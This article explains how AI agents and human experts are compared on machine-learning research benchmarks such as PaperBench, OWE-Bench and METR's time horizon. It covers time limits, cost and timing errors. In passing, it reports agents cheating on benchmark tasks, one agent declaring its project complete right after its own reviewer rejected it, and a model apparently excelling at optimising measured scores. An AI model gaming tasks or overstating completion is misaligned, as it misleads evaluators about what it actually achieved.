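Keeping only the best of three people's attempts raises the human score and leaves the other two people's hours out of the reported time. If all three people on a paper worked 20 hours in the first week and the best of them continued to a total of 48, the published score would be for 48 hours, although finding and finishing that attempt would have taken 88 hours of human work. o1's score, by contrast, was the average of its three runs.

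Keeping o1's best run on each paper, as was done for the human experts, would have raised its score by roughly two to five points, based on the published error margins. The standard error of o1's 36-hour average was 0.3 points over three runs, so the averages of individual runs had a standard deviation of about half a point. If luck on each paper is independent, scores on a single paper would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The best of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the best run would add about two points. The larger error margin from the 12-hour runs gives about five. Either correction is much smaller than the 15-point gap at 48 hours, although it could delay when people moved ahead.

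We cannot make the other half of the correction, which is to replace the best person with an average one. Two of the three people on each paper stopped after the first week, so nobody knows how well they would have done by 48 hours.

The human curve is lower because the participants were new to the work. They were experts in machine learning, but they had not written the papers and had to start from nothing. Matching them to papers they felt confident about only reduced this problem. A researcher at an AI company usually works on a project for months and already knows the code. If reading and setup took a participant six hours, someone who had already done both would reach every score six hours sooner, and might overtake o1 at 18 hours instead of 24. Witkin's complaint about unfamiliar work in METR's timings also applies here.

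The timesheets may also make people look slower than they were, because they include hours when experiments ran unattended. If these made up a third of the first 24 logged hours, the person had done only 16 hours of active work when the scores crossed. An agent's recorded time also includes waiting for experiments, so counting these hours is fair for comparing elapsed time, but it overstates the expert's labour.

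Because participants could use AI assistants, the human curve shows what experts could do with the AI tools of early 2025. Repeating the study today under the same rules would raise both the human and agent curves, because the models are better. Banning AI tools would separate human skill from AI help, but might make it harder to recruit participants. In METR's follow-up to an earlier trial, some developers declined to take part or withheld some work because they expected AI to speed that work up.

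With so few attempts, the crossing at 24 hours could easily have come much earlier or later. The reversal itself is better supported for the models of that time, because o1's score was nearly flat from the first hour, the final gap was wide, and RE-Bench had produced the same pattern with different tasks and people.

### Where the crossing stands for 2026 models

Agents have improved on PaperBench since o1. In tests that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, AiScientist, using GLM-5 with a 24-hour limit, averaged 33.7% over the 20 papers. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, averaged 29.5%. Both scores are below the human score of 41.4%.

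If people passed o1's score of about 27% at 24 hours and improved steadily to 41.4% at 48 hours, they would have passed 33.7% after about 35 hours. By this rough estimate, a year of progress moved the point at which people overtake agents from one day of work to about a day and a half.

That estimate could be badly wrong, partly because the scores are not quite on the same scale. Chen and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, as the judge, and a stricter or more lenient judge would shift every agent score. The choice of papers matters even more. With GLM-5, AiScientist's scores on individual papers ranged from 8.3% to 61.1%, and six of the 20 were above 41.4%. Its average over any three papers could therefore range from 11% to 56%, depending on which three were chosen for the human study.

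These systems are also no longer the strongest. If a current agent scored above 41.4% on the same three papers within a few hours, it would probably lead throughout the 48 hours for which human scores exist. People might still overtake it with more time, but the existing scores could not show that. As agents improve, people need longer to overtake them, and longer human attempts are the most expensive to collect.

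Evaluations of the newest models give less direct evidence, because they compare models with older models or with estimates of human time. According to an online summary titled *METR*, the organisation gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, an unpublished machine learning problem for which researchers had found five key insights. It rediscovered four of them, while an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. An experienced research engineer would need an estimated several days to a week to develop, test and implement these ideas. This estimate indicates how difficult the problem is, but without a timed human attempt, the evaluation cannot show how models and experts would compare after a day or a week. The summary also lists weaknesses that could matter more in longer work, including poor judgment of ideas and too little testing of hypotheses.

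METR (2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, on five tasks before its release, with ten business days of access. PaperBench's participants had up to four weeks, so evaluators with only ten days need human attempts collected in advance. One of the five tasks was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on work that can be checked, and performance on this task was a main reason.

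A public contest provides a kind of human standard, since people have long competed in it. But the record comes from many contributors building on each other's ideas, so it does not correspond to any number of hours of work by one expert. The record also now includes work by agents. A METR note from April 2026 sorts the contributions to the original contest into those made by people and those made by agents.

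Other evidence suggests that people still lead on some work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The test is a useful check on claims that agents have overtaken experts generally. However, it compares the models with a required level of quality instead of timing them against employees, so it does not show how long an employee would need to overtake each model.

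METR's pilot on a fixed research task, published on November 30, 2026, measured human hours directly, but it compared people using one AI with people using another. METR randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the running time of the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an already trained model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a reported speed-up of 1.8 times.

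Random assignment prevents the stronger researchers from choosing the better model, and a fixed task prevents people from bringing only the work they think suits AI. Both improve on studies in which developers choose what to include. The pilot's main weakness is that it had only one task. Making a script run faster has a clear numerical goal and gives quick feedback, and a model that helps a lot with this may help much less with deciding which experiment to run. METR published the pilot as an unpolished note that had less review than its research posts. The speed-up is also for participants working with an AI, so it doesn't show how either model would compare with an expert working alone.

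The pilot's approach is useful for the older comparisons too. METR compared how long each group took to reach the same level, whereas PaperBench's headline result compares scores after a given time. Measuring time to a target avoids choosing a single time limit, but the curator must choose the target instead. In the invented example, an agent making repeated one-hour runs reaches an expected score of 0.43 in two hours, while the person needs about five. For a target of 0.70, the person takes about seven and a half hours and the agent about eight. For a target of 1.1, the person takes about 27 hours and the agent never reaches it.

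## How the time limit changes the ranking of AI agents

A longer time limit can also change which AI agent comes first. The clearest case is in *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 26 engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning. Six models, all running in the same agent software, attempted every task under eight time limits. A task's full limit is between 4 and 18 hours, with a median of 8, and its shortest limit is 1/128 of the full one, which is under four minutes for a median task. The models were run separately at each limit, with four attempts per task at the shorter limits and eight at the full one. A score of 0 matches the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best attainable result. The table gives the scores of four of the models.

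| Share of the full limit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 1/32 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| 1/8 | 27.6 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| 1/4 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 21.4 |
| 1/2 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Full limit | 44.2 | 54.6 | 41.2 | 41.6 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full limit (an eighth is one hour for a median task). The two were about level at a quarter of the limit, and Fable led by 10.4 points at the full limit (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 17.1). This demonstrates a reversal, because the same models did the same tasks in separate runs at each limit and the leads were clear at both the short limits and the full limit. Claude Opus 5.5 only caught up with GPT-6.1 Sol, going from 12 points behind at an eighth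 of the limit to level at the full limit.

The GPT models did better when time was short partly because of how they worked. They used almost all the time allowed under every limit and often ran slow commands in the background while they continued with other work. The Claude models stopped before the limit and, when given more time, spent about half of it waiting for commands to finish. These differences do not explain why the last doubling of time added 11.1 points to Fable's score but only 5.6 to Astra's.

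The choice of tasks may have contributed to Fable's lead at the full limit. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that current agents already did well on, and they tried out candidate tasks on Astra but not on Fable 5.2, so they may have removed some of the tasks Astra did best on. The scores at each limit combine all 26 tasks. On the six machine learning tasks alone, the lead might change at a different time limit, or not at all.

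### Limits measured in minutes

Curators with little money often use much shorter limits. In *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026), ten open models made predictions from tabular data in four Kaggle competitions, with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. Pinchuk took the median of five successful runs for each combination of model, competition and limit, for a total of 600 runs.

Scores improved with time on average, though unevenly. In 23 of the 40 model-competition pairs, the score never got worse as the limit rose. If the limit made no difference, chance would put three scores in improving order one time in six, or about seven times in 40. The longer limits seem to have helped, but the instructions also changed with the limit. At 1,200 seconds, they focused on XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, so some of the gain may be due to better advice.

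First place changed with the time limit on a task about predicting which customers will leave a bank. MiniMax-M2.1 had the best median score at 240 seconds (0.9267, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), and GPT-OSS-120B had the best at 1,200 seconds (0.9280). This is weak evidence that time changed the order, because the top models scored close together, each median came from only five runs, and the instructions differed. On a task about forecasting foot traffic, MiniMax led at all three limits.

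Pinchuk's main leaderboard doesn't show these changes in ranking because it keeps only each model's best relative result across the three time limits. A model that ranks first at any one limit scores 1.0 for that competition, so MiniMax scores 1.0 on the bank task for leading at 240 seconds.

Other studies with short time limits found that the gaps between agents changed size, but did not find a new leader. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares an agent that keeps its experience from earlier tasks with one that starts each task from nothing, in separate runs of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The experienced agent's advantage in final score shrank as the limit rose, which is consistent with the other agent using the extra time to catch up. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), the score of one model, Kimi K3, rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with 180. No other model had the longer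 limit, so the results don't show whether the ranking would have changed. On the machine learning tasks in *Timely Machine* (2026), the first few rounds of code often determined the score, and extra time made little difference.

### Why an early score in a long run can mislead

Testing all eight of OWE-Bench's time limits separately, with the same number of attempts at each, would take about twice as many agent-hours as testing the full limit alone, because the seven shorter limits add up to almost exactly the full limit. Evaluators can use far fewer agent-hours by running each agent once for 24 hours and looking up its score after one, six and twelve hours, as Starace and colleagues did in their long run with o1.

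The shortcut works only if an agent with 24 hours spends the first hour as it would if it had one hour in total. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested this with Malena, a simple agent that spends its whole time limit in one working session. Malena attempted 29 MLE-bench contests under several time limits, using a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompts differed only in the stated time limit and in the reminders of the time left, which appeared whenever the agent ended a turn.

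Malena's scores at the same elapsed time varied considerably with the total time allowed. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the agent changed how it divided its time between exploring new ideas and improving existing ones. For example, an agent with 24 hours might study the data for two hours and then start a ten-hour training run, so it would have nothing good to submit after four hours. With a four-hour limit, the same agent could train a smaller model and submit a decent result on time. Its score four hours into the 24-hour run would therefore understate what it can do with a four-hour limit.

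The Malena experiment used one model, and its scores count whichever submission did best on the hidden test, though a real user could not tell which one that was. Cole and colleagues found a similar effect in a more controlled test, which gave Opus 5.5 either four or eight hours to design an electric aircraft. Opus scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours and no run under either limit used all its time. The agent had twelve test flights in both cases, but it spread them out more under the longer limit, making the last one after a median of 79 minutes instead of 51. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen. A longer stated limit can therefore change the gap between two models even if neither needs the extra time.

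The shortcut seemed to work on two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory. Cole and colleagues compared the final results of half-length runs with the results of full-length runs at the halfway point. The average difference was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence interval included zero. But they chose this comparison after seeing the data, and a curator would not know in advance which tasks the shortcut works on.

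*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 25 tasks in AI infrastructure, such as speeding up the software that trains and runs models. Each model had one run per task, lasting 12 or 24 hours. A model's overall score is 100 if it comes first on every task and 0 if it always comes last. Opus 5.5 overtook Astra as the runs went on. Astra led by 84.0 to 79.2 a quarter of the way through, but Opus led by 89.6 to 80.0 at halfway and by 91.2 to 75.2 at the end.

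One place on one task is worth 20 points before averaging, so Astra's early lead amounts to six places across 25 tasks. That lead is narrow and comes from single runs. The models also used different agent software, with Opus in Claude Code and Astra in Codex. Because the lead changed within long runs, the result does not prove that Astra would win if both models had only three or six hours. The result is consistent with OWE-Bench, where Astra was also stronger early and the Claude models gained more from extra time.

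The ranking of agent designs can also change with the time limit. Chen and colleagues tracked their AiScientist system for 24 hours on MLE-Bench Lite, a subset of 22 MLE-bench contests, with three runs of each. They compared it with Codex and with AIDE, an older design that repeatedly improves its most promising program. Both improved quickly at first and then levelled off. AiScientist started slowly because it spent longer on planning and setting up, but it kept improving and overtook them. By the end, it had won medals in 81.8% of attempts, against 68.2% for Codex and 34.8% for AIDE.

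Chen and colleagues also measured how often AiScientist led in comparisons of runs on the same contest. This pairwise lead rate passed 50% before AiScientist had the higher average score, because its early wins were narrow and some of its losses were large. Suppose an agent leads by one point on 12 contests and trails by five on the other ten. It is ahead in 55% of the comparisons, but its average is 1.7 points lower. The time at which one agent overtakes another therefore depends on whether the curator counts wins or averages scores.

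AIDE and AiScientist both used GLM-5, so the difference between them comes from the agent software. Codex used GPT-5.5, so its difference from the other two could come from the model, the software or both. Both sets of curves come from validation scores within 24-hour runs, so they cannot show how the designs would rank with a shorter limit. AiScientist's slow start seems to come from its design. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran it with a newer model, GLM 5.2, it generally lagged behind the other systems until about the last four hours, when it quickly caught up.

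### Leaderboards that mix 12-hour and 24-hour runs

Public leaderboards often rank agents with different time limits in one list. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) lists ten leading results on MLE-Bench Lite, three with a limit of 12 hours per contest and seven with 24. One agent, PiEvolve, appears twice with the same model, Gemini-3-Pro. It won medals in 74.2% of attempts with 12 hours and 80.3% with 24.

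HASTE, Kim and colleagues' system, won medals in 77.3% of contests with a 12-hour limit. It ranks above PiEvolve when both have 12 hours, but below it when PiEvolve has 24. MLEvolve, another agent running on Gemini-3-Pro, reached 80.3% in 12 hours. In a ranking by medals alone, MLEvolve ties for first place with PiEvolve's 24-hour run, even though PiEvolve had twice as much time.

These differences are small. Each of the 22 contests is worth 4.5 points in a single pass, so HASTE's lead over PiEvolve at 12 hours is less than one contest. Kim and colleagues ran their full campaign only once and estimated the usual noise in public results at about 4.4 points. HASTE also used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the table doesn't list the other agents' hardware. PiEvolve's two entries are the best evidence here that more time helped, but they are little help in judging which agent is better.

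HASTE's 12 hours per contest also leave out earlier work. The system saves lessons from past contests and loads the relevant ones into later runs. It won nine medals on a first pass with no saved lessons, then retried the 13 failed contests with what it had learned and won eight more. The 12-hour limit applied to each run, so those 13 contests got a second attempt as well as the benefit of hours spent on other contests. A company that expects to use the same agent on many similar problems can reasonably spread that learning time over all of them. For a single new problem, the first-pass medal rate of 40.9% is the better guide.

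Systems given the same time limit may not run for the same amount of time. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports a comparison of three systems that automatically build predictive models, each with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. ORCETRA took a median of 120 seconds, FLAML 70 and AutoGluon 62. The comparison ran several jobs at once on one machine. When processors were scarce, FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer models, while ORCETRA kept trying models and ran over the limit.

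### Equal time or equal money

A curator who wants to treat agents equally must choose whether to give them equal time, money or tokens. Suppose a fast, cheap model costs $2 an hour and reads and writes 10 million tokens in that time, while a slow, strong model costs $8 an hour and reads and writes 2.5 million. Their scores on a hypothetical benchmark suite are as follows.

| Hours worked | Fast, cheap model | Slow, strong model |
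|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 25 |
| 8 | 48 | 60 |
| 32 | 52 | 75 |

With eight hours each, the strong model wins by 60 to 48. With $16 each, the fast model wins by 48 to 25, because it can work for eight hours and the strong model for only two. With $64 each, the strong model wins, because the fast model gains little from its extra hours. With 20 million tokens each, the strong model wins by 60 to 40, because it can work for eight hours and the fast model for only two.

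The top-ranked model on OWE-Bench depends on whether models are compared at the same time limit, token use or cost. Fable 5.2 has the highest score at the full time limit. At equal token use, Astra leads at every amount its runs reached, and Fable beats it only by using more tokens. At equal cost, Sol leads from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt. Astra's tokens are more expensive than Fable's. A full Astra attempt used 89 million tokens and cost $235, while a full Fable attempt used 211 million and cost $105. However, Cole and colleagues set only time limits, so these comparisons do not show how a model would behave if it had to plan around a limit on tokens or money.

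The right measure depends on which resource is scarce. Comparing agents at equal wall-clock time suits a user with a deadline, while equal GPU-hours suits a laboratory where projects compete for processors. Tokens are a poor common unit because their price varies so much between models. *MELD* (2026) instead gives every method the same number of scored candidate solutions, but this doesn't account for how long each method takes to produce one. Money is usually the best measure for someone choosing an agent to buy. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) treats the choice of a software agent as a decision under a dollar budget, because small differences in cost per repair add up over hundreds of repairs.

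A comparison at equal cost must include the hardware. With GLM 5.2 and 24 hours per contest, Brilliantov and colleagues estimated that Malena's model use cost $12.12 per run, about six times AiScientist's $1.95, mainly because Malena kept sending its whole growing history back to the model. Each run also used an A100 processor, which costs $24 to $85 a day to rent, so Malena's total cost was only 1.1 to 1.4 times AiScientist's. Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts, while the best of four more elaborate systems won them in 47.1%, so its lead would probably survive a comparison at equal total cost.

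### Agents that stop early

An agent may leave much of its time unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both agents used less than half of their model-use budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A human researcher might well have used those hours to improve the paper.

Some curators prompt agents to continue when they stop early. According to a leaderboard note cited in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, somebody did this manually each time GPT-5.5 stopped early on PostTrainBench, a suite about post-training language models. Hu and colleagues did it automatically for every model. In three runs they selected as examples, the agents then improved their scores by 7.3%, 14.0% and 24.8%.

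Whether to count an early stop against an agent depends on the purpose of the test. A user who leaves an agent working overnight gets whatever it submits, so poor judgment about when to stop is part of its performance. A curator who wants to know what a model can achieve in 24 hours should prompt every model to continue if it stops early. Otherwise the ranking partly reflects which models received that prompt. Reporting the time used beside each score would also help, since an agent that stops early may score lower but also cost less to run.

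Stopping can also be sensible. In the aircraft task, Opus usually submitted within 20 minutes of its last test flight, because it had no good way to check further changes. When Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on the concrete and memory-layout tasks another hour, the average score rose by only half a point, and Opus's memory-layout score fell by about five points. Scores can fall because OWE-Bench grades the last submission. Hu and colleagues report the best valid score from each run, so further work can't lower an agent's score in their suite.

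## Using human working time to measure difficulty

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human work, so a curator who uses it can give agents and people different time limits. The curator still has to decide whose attempts to count and how to treat tasks that nobody finished.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

METR starts by timing skilled people. For the original suite of 170 tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports more than 800 human reference attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks lasting seconds, but in only 286 of 558 at the longer ones. METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task.

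METR then runs each agent on each task, about eight times in the original study, and counts every run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a score, so METR has to choose a pass mark. For RE-Bench tasks, which it treats as eight hours long, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The next step is to fit a curve for each model, on the assumption that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t),

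where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50% and rises as success becomes more likely. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log2(t) = α/β, and the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose t is in minutes and the fit gives α = 4.8 and β = 0.6. The 50% horizon is then 2^(4.8/0.6) = 2^8, or 256 minutes (4 hours 16 minutes). The same curve predicts success on 92% of attempts at 16-minute tasks and 23% of attempts at 17-hour tasks. The log-odds of an 80% chance are 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((4.8 − 1.386)/0.6), or about 52 minutes.

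Because β can differ between models, which model leads can depend on the success rate chosen. A second model with α = 7.6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 3 hours 14 minutes and an 80% horizon of 74 minutes. The first model is ahead at 50% and the second at 80%, on the same tasks with the same timings. In a modelling note published in March, METR (2026) gave every model the same β. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's usual method. It also rules out such reversals, because the model with the higher α leads at every success rate.

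Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was 207 days in the original paper, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

### Tasks without usable timings

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 (about 66) lack a usable human timing, for example because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for these tasks instead. They include 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and about one in five of the other 197.

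METR compared estimates with later timings of the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's length, so a task estimated at five hours probably takes between 75 minutes and 20 hours. A single person's time is not much more accurate, with 80% of attempts falling within a factor of three. Under METR's model of the errors, though, the geometric mean of four successful attempts would have an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.6.

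The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR gave agents and people a small set of repairs to make to its own software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents succeeded as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than it would expect from the maintainers' times. On work like this, a five-hour horizon based on contractors' times might be 17 minutes to an hour based on maintainers' times. Readers who use a horizon to compare AI with experts therefore need to know which experts METR timed.

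### What timing errors do to horizons and trends

The formula shows why multiplying every human time by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. Suppose every human time in the suite should be twice as long, so that the correct time is T = 2t. Since log2(t) = log2(T) − 1, the fitted formula becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = (α + β) − β log2(T),

and the 50% horizon becomes 2^((α + β)/β), which is twice the old one. This is true of every model, so all the points on the chart move up by the same distance and the models stay in the same order.

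An error that grows with the length of the task changes the trend. Suppose a recorded time t should be c·t^γ, where c and γ are positive constants. A recorded horizon h should then be c·h^γ. Each doubling of the recorded horizon multiplies the corrected one by 2^γ, so if the recorded horizon doubles every D months, the corrected horizon doubles every D/γ months. With γ = 0.8, a doubling time of four months becomes five. The order of the models doesn't change, because a longer recorded horizon always gives a longer corrected one.

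A γ of 0.8 is a large error. If the times for one-minute tasks are right, a task recorded as eight hours would actually take about 2 hours 20 minutes, so METR would be overstating the length of its eight-hour tasks by a factor of 3.4.

Different timing conventions may already have produced an error of this kind. SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to open-source software, and annotators estimated how long each would take an engineer. When METR applied its method to those tasks, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggests that the annotators had in mind an engineer who knew the code, so their estimates for the easier tasks may have been shorter than the time METR's contractors would need. If that were the whole explanation, γ would be about 0.49. There may be other causes,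 but the difference is a good reason not to compare doubling times directly between suites that were timed differently.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, revising the human time for 26 of those it changed. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR removed or changed tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat on them. It also switched to different software for running the tests.

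The table gives METR's 50% horizons, in minutes, for the seven models with published estimates under both versions.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
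| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models are in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The later version of GPT-4 had a clear lead over the earlier one on the original suite, but almost none on the new one.

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them, so the unchanged figure is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems.

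METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. To measure the effect of the new software, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, though all the new results were within the old confidence intervals.

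Correcting for γ = 0.8 would lengthen the new doubling time from 131 days to 164, almost exactly the old figure. Adding and repairing tasks therefore changed the recent trend about as much as a severe timing error would, even though METR was trying to keep measuring the same thing.

### Random errors and the shape of the curve

METR's estimates of human working time are sometimes too long and sometimes too short. In its January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) said that adding random errors to the human times had made little difference to its results. The March modelling note found that it was no longer safe to assume such errors cancel out for the strongest models.

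If METR has misjudged the lengths of many tasks at random, the tasks it lists as longest will tend to be ones it overestimated. A model that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. Weaker models fail these tasks anyway, so the error has little effect on their time horizons.

METR estimated the effect of errors in the human times in two ways. It first counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. It then added more error to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the correction was small for models before Opus 4.5. The second method is speculative because nobody can observe the error-free times, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and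 60%. If the central estimate is right, the correction for recent models removes about two and a half months of progress, assuming horizons double every four months.

The shape of the fitted curve also matters, because it can shorten a model's horizon when its results improve. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard formula treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Of two models with identical results on long tasks, the one that makes more mistakes on easy tasks could therefore receive the longer horizon. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial effect, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the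 suite's longest tasks.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Correcting a mistake in METR's fitting method also lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, including its five RE-Bench tasks. Removing the public tasks cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6 passed every run on three of the RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.5 had passed 0%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR attributes the result to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at improving a measured score, which those tasks require. This suggests that a few similar tasks account for much of the model's lead over Opus 4.5. METR considers task selection a more important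 source of uncertainty than any of its statistical choices.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They compared two statistical models of their own with the version of METR's formula in which every AI has the same β.

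Their first model replaces the straight line with a flexible curve f, so that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log2(t)).

The curve converts human working time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, meaning several smooth pieces joined together. It can bend but never falls as human time increases, and the same curve applies to all the AIs.

The second model draws on item-response theory, a statistical method for exams that infers how hard each question is from who answers it correctly. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, the group of similar tasks it belongs to, and factors specific to it. Two tasks that both take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty, as they often do in practice.

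The item-response model also allows for correlation between an AI's repeated runs on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if these runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so eight runs on one task provide much less information than single runs on eight different tasks.

In both models, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but it rises steadily below and above that range. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that an AI can move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart shows both moves as the same tenfold increase.

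When success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a small difference in success rate can produce a large difference in time horizon, the task length at which a model passes 50% of tasks. Suppose model A passes 49% of three-minute tasks and 46% of 25-minute tasks, while model B passes 54% and 51%. Model A's horizon is under three minutes and model B's is over 25 minutes, so model B's is more than eight times as long, although its success rate is only five percentage points higher at each length.

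To check that the flexible curves were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 groups of related tasks into five parts and predicted the results in each part from the other four. Both of their models were more accurate than METR's formula on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which the flat stretch affects most. For some of these AIs, the new horizon was outside METR's original confidence interval.

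None of this contradicts METR's broad trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's α on a suitable scale instead of its time horizon, the points nearly matched those on METR's chart. The chart seems to be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The ratio of two AIs' time horizons is a poor guide to how much they differ. Nguyen and Fithian found that AIs with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes had similar success rates at every task length. When two AIs have attempted the same tasks, their success rates at several task lengths are more informative.

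The strongest current models are far past this flat stretch, but longer tasks could contain another. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that new, longer tasks will follow the same straight line. They also treat METR's human times as correct, so their method cannot show whether errors in those times cause some of the flatness.

### Failed attempts and stronger experts

Leaving out failed human attempts makes the recorded times shorter. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. METR takes the geometric mean of the successes, which is about 2 hours 27 minutes. Counting the failed attempt as six hours would raise the mean by 35%, to 3 hours 18 minutes, and even that is too low because the third person would have needed more than six hours to finish.

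*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated METR's results with failed human attempts included, which raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The best estimate is probably a smaller increase, because some of the people who failed might have finished quickly with the right tool or a working machine. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in this and every other version of the analysis. This is consistent with the derivation above, because the correction raises all the horizons by fairly similar proportions. Even if the newest model gained the full 47% and the oldest 28%, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to the whole trend.

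ErnestScribbler also treated the human times as uncertain, with more uncertainty for tasks that few people had finished or that had only an estimate. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The effect would be much larger if every human time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Horizons would then change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of ten hours could really be a little over four hours or as much as 23.

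The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, because stronger people work faster. Suppose METR timed one-minute tasks correctly, but a typical professional would take 32 hours on a task recorded as taking 16. Then γ in the earlier formula would be about 1.1, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be about 3.6, so AI would be improving faster than METR's chart shows.

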